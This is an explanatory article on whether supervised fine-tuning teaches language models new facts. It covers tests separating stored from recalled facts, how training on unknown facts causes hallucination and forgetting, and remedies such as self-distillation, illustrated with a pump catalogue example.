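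But the right start can also help a model guess. A model that has no idea who makes a certain pump might complete "Gr" as "Grundfos" because that is a famous pump maker. Sok and colleagues therefore call these errors "cue-recoverable" and do not assume that the model held the fact. Two other results do suggest recall. The models continued a correct start more confidently than a wrong start of the same type that had seemed equally probable beforehand, and most of the errors that the cue corrected also disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. The test is useless for a pressure rating, because the first token of "10 bar" may be "10", which reveals the whole answer.

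### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues use a different method that works on any model, including those available only through a paid service. They test each fact under two sets of conditions, one close to the text the model probably learned it from and one closer to how a user would ask.

For example, Wikipedia's article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. One test gives the model the article's text up to the word "bassist" and lets it continue. A second gives the same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The second is included because models trained to follow instructions may continue a passage plausibly without stating the fact. Base models, by contrast, have trouble with questions. The model also gets four questions without the passage.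 Two ask for the bassist in different words, and two name him and ask for the band.

The model answers each question eight times. If *c* of its answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is *g* = *c*/(*c* + *i*). Writing *E* for the two tests with the passage and *Q* for the four questions without it, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded:}\ \ \exists\, q\in E,\ g(q)>0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \ \forall\, q\in Q,\ g(q)>0.5$$

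A model encodes a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one test with the passage, and knows the fact if it usually succeeds on all four questions without the passage. Calderon and colleagues run the four questions both with and without "thinking", which is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. They never allow thinking in the tests with the passage, because the model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

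They applied these definitions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, using a benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts called WikiProfile. Each fact gets one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
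| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. These models failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. GPT-5.2 encoded fewer facts (92.1%), but it also had more recall failures than encoding failures.

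In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. We would expect a smaller gap if thinking mostly helped models guess or deduce answers. These models also answered more consistently with thinking, a further sign that they were finding a stored answer and not just trying more possibilities. The Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, found the right answer somewhat more often but less consistently when told to reason step by step.

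Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most visited fifth, it encoded 99.5% of the facts and directly recalled 84.6% of those it had encoded.

The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how the researchers define them. A model that can always name a band's bassist but cannot name the band when given the bassist does not count as knowing the fact. By this rule, GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded. If we count only questions that run in the same direction as the article, it failed on 17%. The pump company would care only about the second kind of figure, because customers ask for a pump's rating and nobody could name a pump from "10 bar" alone.

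The test for storage is lenient. A model has two chances to pass, and the passage of about a hundred words may help it guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to pick facts that a reader could not guess from the passage. The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, saw the same passages and succeeded on only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages do not simply give the answers away. But a larger model is probably better at guessing from the same hints, so some of the facts it appears to store may be guesses.

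The grade also ignores refusals, so a model that declines seven times and answers correctly once gets a perfect 1. Refusals and other ungradable answers made up less than 5% of responses in this study, but an assistant that often declines could appear to know facts it rarely states.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rate between their two wordings for any model. This seems at odds with HalluEditBench, where some errors depended on how the question was asked. But a model could get one fact right only with the first wording and another only with the second, and the two rates would still be equal. Using several wordings is therefore safer for diagnosing individual facts.

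### Choosing a remedy for the pumps

The 95–98% figure may not hold for the pump company's facts, so the company has to run the test on its own facts. WikiProfile covers relatively prominent facts from a source that developers are likely to favor when they assemble training text. An industrial catalogue may have appeared on the web only once or twice, and some of its data sheets may never have been public.

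Suppose the assistant gives wrong ratings for 160 pumps. For 120 of them, the catalogue page was public before the developers collected their training text, and the other 40 pumps are newer. The company gives the assistant each page up to the pressure figure and lets it continue. It supplies the correct rating for 48 of the older pumps and 8 of the newer ones. The model cannot have seen the newer ratings, so those 8 must be guesses, which puts its success rate from guessing at 20%. If it guesses equally well for the older pumps, and *s* is the number of older ratings that it has stored, then

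$$48 = s + 0.2\,(120 - s), \qquad s = 30$$

The company should therefore treat about 30 of the 160 errors as recall failures and about 130 as missing knowledge. Without the newer pumps as a control, it would have counted 56 recall failures. The company can't tell from this estimate which of the 48 successes were guesses, but it can tell that most of the errors come from missing knowledge.

For the recall failures, the cheapest option to try is letting the model think before it answers, which requires no training. If the extra delay and cost are unacceptable, SFT may make the stored ratings easier to produce. The company has to supply the missing ratings, either by putting the data sheet in the prompt or by training the model on the figures. Training on missing facts is risky, because Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned Unknown facts slowly and became less accurate on other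 facts as it learned them.

When the tests disagree about a pump, the company should assume that the rating is missing and put the data sheet in the prompt. If the rating was stored after all, the company has done some unnecessary work, but the customer still gets the right figure. If the company instead assumes that a missing rating is stored and tunes only for better recall, the assistant will probably go on inventing a figure. This advice does not extend to refusals, because training the assistant to say "I don't know" about every pump that SliCK labels Unknown will also teach it to decline some questions that it could have answered with a little thinking.

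## Why does imitating correct answers not supply the facts behind them?

People who say that fine-tuning can't teach facts often conflate two claims. The first is that a student, the model in training, does not acquire facts that its teacher knows but that never appear in the tuning data. This follows from what the data contain. The second is that ordinary SFT teaches slowly even the facts that do appear. Testing this requires experiments, and the answer may vary with the model and the training method.

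### Facts that only the teacher knows

Suppose the pump company has a stronger model write the training answers. This model can give all 400 pressure ratings correctly, but the company asks it about only 300 pumps. A second model that gives the same answers for those 300 pumps, but would give wrong ratings for the other 100, would produce an identical training set. The same training run on either set would then produce the same assistant, so whether the stronger model is right about the other 100 pumps has no effect on the assistant.

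The exception is a fact that the student can work out. If the manufacturer puts the rating in the model number, 300 examples may be enough to teach the rule. An example might also supply one step of a deduction that the student can complete with its own knowledge. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for gains of this kind. They tuned two open models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, only on MaybeKnown facts, which the untuned model got right with only some prompts. They then retested about 169,000 facts, most of which were not in the tuning data.

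Tuning helped mostly with facts that the models had already partly learned. In Qwen2, 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, compared with only 3% of the Unknown facts. In LLaMA3, the figures were 43% and 8%. Some of this movement is noise, because a fact can change category between two tests of the same model. Li and colleagues retested the untuned model to check for this, and they attribute a significant part of the movement to tuning.

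Gudibande and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure of broad imitation. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and the researchers thought it unreasonable to expect a set of conversations roughly a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data to close that gap.

### What the student learns in place of the fact

An example answer that depends on a fact the student lacks still changes the student. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described how. Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce what an expert did, and SFT on written answers is one form of it. The expert acts on information that the model may not have. If *h* is the missing information and *x* is the answer, the closest imitation the model can manage is

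$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from *P*(*x*) is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's prior and then answering as if the model had looked it up.

In a hypothetical group of pumps that the assistant knows nothing about and cannot tell apart, 40% are rated at 10 bar, 35% at 16 bar and 25% at 6 bar. Staff wrote the example answers from the data sheets, so every example states a figure without hesitation. Unless the assistant memorises the individual pumps, it minimises its loss by giving the three figures probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If it samples its answers with those probabilities, it will be right 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 35%, of the time, and it will phrase its wrong answers exactly like its right ones.

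The same training removes any habit of declining. If the assistant starts out declining these questions 90% of the time, it has 10% of its probability left for figures. That adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss on each of these examples. The loss falls as the assistant stops declining, even if it never learns any of the ratings.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, using examples about *Star Wars* that the news site The Decoder reported. If a model already contains the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it on that answer teaches it to give correct answers. If it has no information about *Solo*, the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to name the film teaches it to answer even when it lacks the facts. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would fabricate more for this reason.

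Imitating refusals can instead teach a model to withhold facts it has learned. Suppose the teacher is a general-purpose model that was not trained on the pump catalogue, and it responds that it does not have the rating for one pump. The assistant was trained on the catalogue and, before fine-tuning, gave the correct rating of 10 bar with a probability of 0.8. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal to 0.95, the probability of "10 bar" can be at most 0.05. The training example does not indicate that the teacher refused because it lacked the fact, so the assistant may start to refuse for similar pumps too. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warns of this problem when people train open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

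A before-and-after test would show a new error on that pump, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the assistant had lost the fact. Gao notes that a model that knows more than its demonstrator can seem less knowledgeable than it is. He considers the opposite case, in which the model knows less than the demonstrator, more dangerous because it "fails silently", meaning that the model gives no sign that it has guessed.

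Goldberg says that his version of the argument "provably holds", but part of it depends on how models behave in practice. He writes that when the model being trained lacks an answer, it may memorise that one pair of question and answer, which does no harm but helps with nothing else. Or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The argument does not establish how often each will happen. In the comments on his essay, one reader objected that if training adjusts all of a model's parameters, it could simply teach the missing fact. Another cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in which models trained with SFT made things up less often than the base models did, and said they would remain sceptical until they saw convincing evidence.

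### Training on facts that the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues ran a suitable experiment the following year. They trained PaLM 2-S on 6,142 questions from EntityQuestions that covered 12 types of fact, such as where a place is or whom a person married. They kept the training set the same size but varied the share of its facts that were Unknown, a SliCK label, from none to all. The Unknown facts were real. The researchers had considered inventing facts, but an invented fact, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama, might contradict something the model had already learned. The experiment would then have tested how a model revises a fact rather than how it learns a new one.

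They trained each version for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, after which the model answered every training question correctly. They also saved each version at the epoch when it was most accurate on separate development questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. Stopping there is called early stopping. No person, place or thing appeared in both the training set and the test set.

At early stopping, the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. This is evidence that SFT teaches new facts slowly. It doesn't show that SFT can't teach them, because the model eventually learned all the Unknown examples, at least in the wording used for training.

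To test whether the Unknown examples did harm or only took the place of more useful ones, the researchers deleted them from each training set and trained on what was left. At early stopping, deleting them barely changed test accuracy. After 50 epochs, the models trained with Unknown examples were less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. The accuracy of models trained only on Known facts barely changed between early stopping and 50 epochs, so long training alone cannot explain the damage.

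The researchers then combined the results from every epoch and every mixture in a linear regression:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s count the Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned so far. Learning Known examples equal to a tenth of the training set raises predicted test accuracy by 0.73 percentage points, while learning the same number of Unknown examples lowers it by 0.83 points. If the whole training set is Unknown and the model has learned all of it, predicted accuracy is 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6%. Measured accuracy was 25.8%, so the linear formula is only an approximation.

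The regression has an *R*² of 0.86, so these two shares account for 86% of the variation in accuracy. This is slightly weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because successive epochs of one training run resemble each other and are not independent. The regression alone cannot show that learning Unknown facts causes the fall in accuracy, but the deletion experiment makes that interpretation much more plausible.

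Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were absent from the training data, such as who founded a company. The drop was up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the types used in training. The coefficient for Unknown examples on the seven absent types was −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering questions without knowing the answers, as the behaviour-cloning argument predicts, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

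### What the overall score hides

In another set of runs, the researchers trained on one category of fact at a time and scored each category of test question separately. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at early stopping, then after 50 epochs. "Natural mix" means the proportions in which the four categories occur in the dataset.

| Tuning data | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
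|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 0.6 → 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 | 0.4 → 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 | 0.6 → 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 1.8 → 2.5 |

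In the row for Unknown tuning data, the model had learned all 6,142 facts in its training set after 50 epochs, yet it correctly answered only 3.2% of the Unknown questions outside that set. Even that small gain may come from better guessing, since a model that has seen hundreds of birthplaces learns which towns come up often. The tuned model's accuracy on the facts it had known best dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%.

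The same model's overall score fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, a much smaller drop than its 40-point loss on HighlyKnown facts. The overall drop was smaller partly because those facts made up less than a quarter of the 10,481 test questions, and another third were Unknown questions, which the model got wrong at both points. By 50 epochs the model had lost about 980 correct answers on HighlyKnown questions and 440 on MaybeKnown ones, but a gain of about 200 across the other two categories offset part of the loss.

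The damage is harder to see after tuning on WeaklyKnown facts. The overall score drops by less than four points, from 39.2% to 35.4%, which a developer might accept in exchange for a better-behaved model. But accuracy on HighlyKnown facts falls by more than 21 points, so the model now gets wrong about a quarter of the questions it used to answer reliably. The developer can see this loss only if someone labelled the questions before tuning.

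Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall score at early stopping, 43.6% against 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples, which contain the facts the model knows best. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions. The test facts were not in the training data, so the model must have become better at producing facts it already held. This fits the suggestion that targeted imitation improved LLaMA's recall. For the pump company, it suggests that the best examples for fixing recall failures are about pumps that the assistant sometimes gets right.

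### Replacing the unknown answers with refusals

Gekhman and colleagues also took the training set that was half Known and half Unknown and changed every Unknown answer to "I don't know". At early stopping, the model trained on the original set answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the changed set answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, the first model's accuracy had dropped to 38.8%. The second model answered slightly fewer questions, 55.6%, and still got 61.8% of those right.

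The refusals therefore prevented most of the damage from long training, but they also reduced the number of correct answers. The model with refusals answered about 36% of all test questions correctly (58.7% × 61.8%), compared with 43% for the original version, a net loss of about 700 correct answers. The refusals blocked some facts the model had learned, even though the researchers had matched them to its own knowledge rather than a teacher's. A company that copies a teacher's refusals should expect to lose more correct answers.

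This result supports the idea that a model copies how its examples treat unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues. In that study, when a tuned model could not answer a question, its reply resembled the answers its training data had paired with unfamiliar examples.

### How far the findings carry

The experiment used one model, full fine-tuning and answers of a few words. A paragraph about a pump would mix known and unknown facts, and the researchers say their method needs changes before it can filter such text. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier studies in general for relying on questions without documents and for mixing types of knowledge in the training data.

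The researchers also measured fabrication indirectly, using test accuracy as a proxy. They reasoned that any tuned model will fail the Unknown questions, so a difference in accuracy between two tuned models must come from facts that the untuned model held. This reasoning is sound for that comparison. The models had no refusals in their training data and answered every question, so a wrong answer was nearly always a false claim.

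But accuracy can't show whether a model invents more answers to questions about things it never knew, because it was already getting those questions wrong. That is the behaviour Gao, Schulman and Goldberg were worried about. A model that had learned to guess only when it was ignorant would still get the HighlyKnown questions right, so the drop from 95.6% to 55.8% means that either the guessing also spread to questions the model could have answered, or training damaged the stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination and leave the distinction to later work.

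The main result has held up on other models. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Their held-out facts were all HighlyKnown, so Unknown questions could not lower the score. In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within one or two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they left the Unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%. The larger models showed the same pattern.

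The size of the damage varies much more than its direction. In the 2024 experiment, tuning on a natural mix in which about a third of the facts were Unknown lowered PaLM 2-S's score on HighlyKnown questions by only 2.5 points. Kaplan and colleagues used a larger share of Unknown facts, a higher learning rate and much smaller models, and any of these could explain the larger loss. None of their models reasons before it answers, and reasoning might recover some of the lost answers. A company can't use a figure from either paper to predict what tuning will do to its own assistant.

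The timing of the harm may vary too. With PaLM 2-S, early stopping avoided most of the harm because the model lost old facts only as it learned new ones. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), training on facts about new individuals quickly damaged what the models knew about earlier ones, while the models learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped. If the pump assistant behaves like that, it could lose old ratings without gaining many new ones even if the company stops training early.

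According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 responded to such findings by keeping their instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pre-training. The pump company can do the same when it tunes for format or recall, but not when it tries to teach the 130 or so ratings its assistant lacks.

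## Can fine-tuning itself cause new factual errors?

Training the pump company's assistant on the 130 or so ratings it lacks could cause two kinds of new error. The assistant might get ratings wrong that it used to get right, or it might become more likely to invent a rating for a pump it has no information about. An experiment that measures one kind of error can easily miss the other.

### Losing old facts while learning new ones

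Kaplan and colleagues measured the first kind by training models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and testing them on other HighlyKnown facts. The questions were about the country a place is in, a capital city, the language of a work and the country a work comes from.

In the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the 15-point fall from the 93% peak began only after the model had learned the answer format, and it levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of the Unknown facts. These are the final percentages of correct answers:

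| Training data | Known training facts | Unknown training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and Unknown | 99.0 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Known only | 99.9 | – | 95.8 |

The second row shows that the loss comes from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself. Larger models lost less. Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen ended at 85–86% after training on the mixture, compared with 95–97% after training on Known facts only.

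Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. On WeaklyKnown questions, however, it started at 15–17% and stayed near 14% when the model trained on the mixture, but dropped to 4–5% when the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice with easily recalled facts makes the harder ones less accessible. So a company that leaves Unknown facts out of its training data can still make the model somewhat less accurate, and a test made up only of facts the model knew well would not detect the loss.

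### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for the loss. The first is behaviour cloning, which would teach the model to answer without using its stored knowledge. If this is the cause, training on a given number of unknown facts should produce about the same loss whatever the facts look like.

A second possibility is that the model runs out of capacity to store facts, so new facts displace old ones. If so, the model should lose more old facts as the number of new facts grows, and the losses should affect old facts of every kind.

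The third explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so storing a fact about one town also shifts its answers about similarly represented towns. If so, the damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones, and even a large number of facts about very different things should do little harm.

### Name-like places and random identifiers

To distinguish between these predictions, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country at random. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the small Qwen model learned all of them every time.

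Fine-tuning on a million facts about name-like places lowered accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points, compared with about 4 points for the same number of facts about random identifiers. The paper calls the smaller drop near-zero forgetting, which is fair by comparison, although 4 points would still matter to a company.

The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured how closely the untuned model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

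| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

A simplified model of memory explains why the loss would follow similarity. Each subject *x*, such as Milan, has a vector *k*ₓ, its key, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*_y. A matrix *W* holds the stored facts, and the score of answer *y* for subject *x* is *u*_yᵀ*Wk*ₓ. The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject *n*, answer *a* and learning rate η, adds η(*u*ₐ − *ū*)*k*ₙᵀ to *W*, where *ū* is the average of the answer vectors weighted by their current probabilities. For an old subject *x*, the score of each answer then changes by

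$$\Delta s_y(x) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_n, k_x\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. Suppose "Italy" leads "Greece" by 2 for Milan, and training on a group of invented Greek towns would close that gap by 3 if their keys were identical to Milan's. With an overlap of 0.71, the gap closes by 2.1 and the model places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.45, the gap closes by 1.35 and the model still answers "Italy". Kaplan and colleagues use their equations only to predict which facts will degrade more, not by how much.

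Product names in one catalogue often differ by only a digit or two. If interference works for pumps as it does for towns, training the model on a new rating is most likely to make it misstate the ratings of the pumps with the most similar names, so the company should include those pumps in its test.

### How much the test settles

The result is strong evidence against the simple capacity explanation. The model stored a million new facts about random identifiers with little loss of existing knowledge, so it can't have lacked capacity when far fewer name-like facts caused more loss. A model much closer to its storage limit might behave differently.

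Behaviour cloning is harder to rule out. A general habit of guessing would not explain why the two kinds of name did very different damage, since training on each involved the same number of unanswerable questions. But the model may have learned to guess only about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee", which are easy to recognise. A guessing habit that spreads to similar-looking questions would also produce the steady increase in the table above.

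Measurements inside the model fit interference better than a habit of guessing, which would not need to change how the model represents a place like Milan. In the runs with 10,000 new facts, the model's representations of the held-out places shifted by about 5% during the first epoch, whichever names it was learning. The shift stopped there with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like places.

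The experiment used only questions that the model could answer before tuning, so it didn't test the original worry about behaviour cloning, which concerned questions the model could never answer. Interference could therefore explain most of the lost facts, and behaviour cloning most of the invented ones. The pump company has to test for the two errors separately, checking for lost facts on pumps whose ratings the assistant knew before tuning and for invented facts on pumps whose ratings it didn't know.

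### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the second kind of error. They argue that when a model can't learn the individual answers to its unfamiliar training examples, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. It ends up with one "blind guess" for all of them:

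$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the training answer to example *i*, and *P* is a set of answer probabilities that does not depend on the question. For SFT, the best *P* is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. The assistant that gave 10, 16 and 6 bar in the same proportions as its training examples had learned this mix. The researchers expected a model to fall back on the same *P* for unfamiliar questions after training.

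They tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, while half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C. Both tuned models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing all four letters equally, and the second towards choosing B or C, even when the right answer was A or D.

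A second experiment used trivia questions with short answers. The researchers rated each question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the untuned model and counting the wrong ones. They compared models fine-tuned on three training sets. The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question declined more often instead. The third training set had the same number of "I don't know" answers but assigned them without regard to familiarity, and how often the resulting model declined did not depend on how familiar the question was.

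This is direct evidence for the behaviour-cloning argument, because the models differed only in their training answers, and their errors changed accordingly. The first two models both still answered most familiar questions correctly, so a test of only known facts would have shown little difference between a model that invents answers and one that declines to answer.

### Training answers that are too good

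Longer answers raise a related problem, because one answer can mix facts the model knows with facts it does not. In a pilot study for *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had an untuned Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents in its prompt. The documents made the biographies more accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and asked both copies, without documents, about 183 other people. FActScore, an automatic measure, splits a biography into separate claims and gives the percentage that are correct according to Wikipedia.

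| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untuned, with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The model trained on the more accurate data made two more false claims per biography than the other tuned model, and about the same number of correct ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the documents supplied details the model did not know, and that training on them encouraged it to write other details it did not know.

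A gap of 2.2 points on 183 people is small, and chance could account for some of it. The effect was much larger when the researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the second tuned model to prefer biographies written with documents over those written from memory. Its FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims per biography. This method differs from SFT, but it also pushes the model towards answers it lacks the knowledge to write.

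The pilot does not show whether the additional false claims replaced facts the model used to get right or filled gaps it always had. It is still a warning for the pump company, whose staff write full and accurate answers from data sheets that the assistant will not see when a customer asks.

### Which facts suffer, and whether they are gone

The damage can be very uneven, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* shows with 3,000 invented people. Each has a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, which the paper calls a major. The researchers first taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of them through further pre-training. They kept half of these for testing and used the other half as known facts for fine-tuning. In each of four further runs, they replaced the known facts about one attribute with facts about the 1,000 people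 that the model had never met. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the test people after three epochs:

| Attribute tested | All training facts known | This attribute unknown | A different attribute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 52.1–53.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 | 61.8–63.5 |
| Major | 51.9 | 24.4 | 50.8–51.3 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 42.6–44.5 |

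Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by half or more, but accuracy on the other three hardly changed. An average over all four would not have shown that the harm was concentrated in one attribute. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with real facts from Wikidata.

The damage was also much worse when every training example of an attribute was unknown to the model, and even a small number of such examples then did serious harm. When some known examples remained, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones dominated. The pump company should therefore include some pressure ratings that the assistant already knows when it trains on ones the assistant lacks.

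In a further experiment, the model learned to answer questions that needed some reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year is an odd number. Training it on unknown facts for one such task lowered its accuracy on that task by 26%. Accuracy fell by 17% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by only 7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording. A test that uses new wording might therefore miss damage that customers would see if their questions resembled the training examples.

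A model can still hold facts that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. The same researchers also trained a model on unknown facts and then finished with known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well. The final examples did not mention the test people, so they can't have retaught those facts. The model must have kept many of them but had trouble producing them.

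Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the prompt. They tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on known facts from EntityQuestions and another on unknown ones. They counted a fact as known if the untuned model got it right with at least one prompt. After full training, the copy tuned on known facts answered 38.5% of the test questions correctly, and the other answered 24.8%. When the prompt included solved examples with written-out reasoning, the scores were 42.2% and 39.0%, so the gap shrank from nearly 14 points to about 3.

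The researchers tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the copy tuned on unknown facts, which makes the gap look somewhat smaller. Better prompts did not always narrow the gap. For copies tuned and tested on MMLU, they raised both scores but widened the gap from about 3 points to 13. Gong and colleagues compared two tuned models, so the gap does not measure how much either one lost during tuning.

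If the model answered a plain question correctly before fine-tuning and now needs help from the prompt, that still counts as factual forgetting. The customer gets a wrong pressure rating whether the model has lost the fact or just can't retrieve it without help. But in the second case, the company may be able to recover the answer with a better prompt or a little more training. To tell the cases apart, the company should test the tuned assistant with the prompt customers will use, then add solved examples and see which new errors disappear.

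### Holding the model near its earlier answers

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as its teacher. They first trained on Known facts for one epoch, so that the model learned the answer format, and froze a copy. They then trained on Known and Unknown facts together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{T,j}}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\theta,j}}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

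The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second compares the frozen teacher *T* with the model in training, θ, at each token position *j* in the set *M*. The *z*s are the scores each model assigns to every possible token, and softmax turns them into probabilities. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ, which was 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature τ, which was 0.5, gives the most probable tokens more weight in the comparison.

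The penalty allows the model to learn new facts but limits how far each one can shift its probabilities. In the simplest case, λ and τ both equal 1 and the answer is a single token. If the teacher gives the training answer a probability of *q*, the loss is lowest when the model gives it (1 + *q*)/2 and halves the teacher's probability for every other answer. Suppose the teacher gives 16 bar a probability of 0.6, 6 bar 0.3 and 10 bar 0.1, and the data sheet lists 10 bar. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing the probability of 10 bar towards 1. Self-distillation stops at 0.55 for 10 bar, 0.30 for 16 bar and 0.15 for 6 bar, which makes the right figure the most probable with a much smaller change to the model. An assistant that samples from these probabilities would still state a wrong figure 45% of the time, so the company should run its test with the same settings that customers will get.

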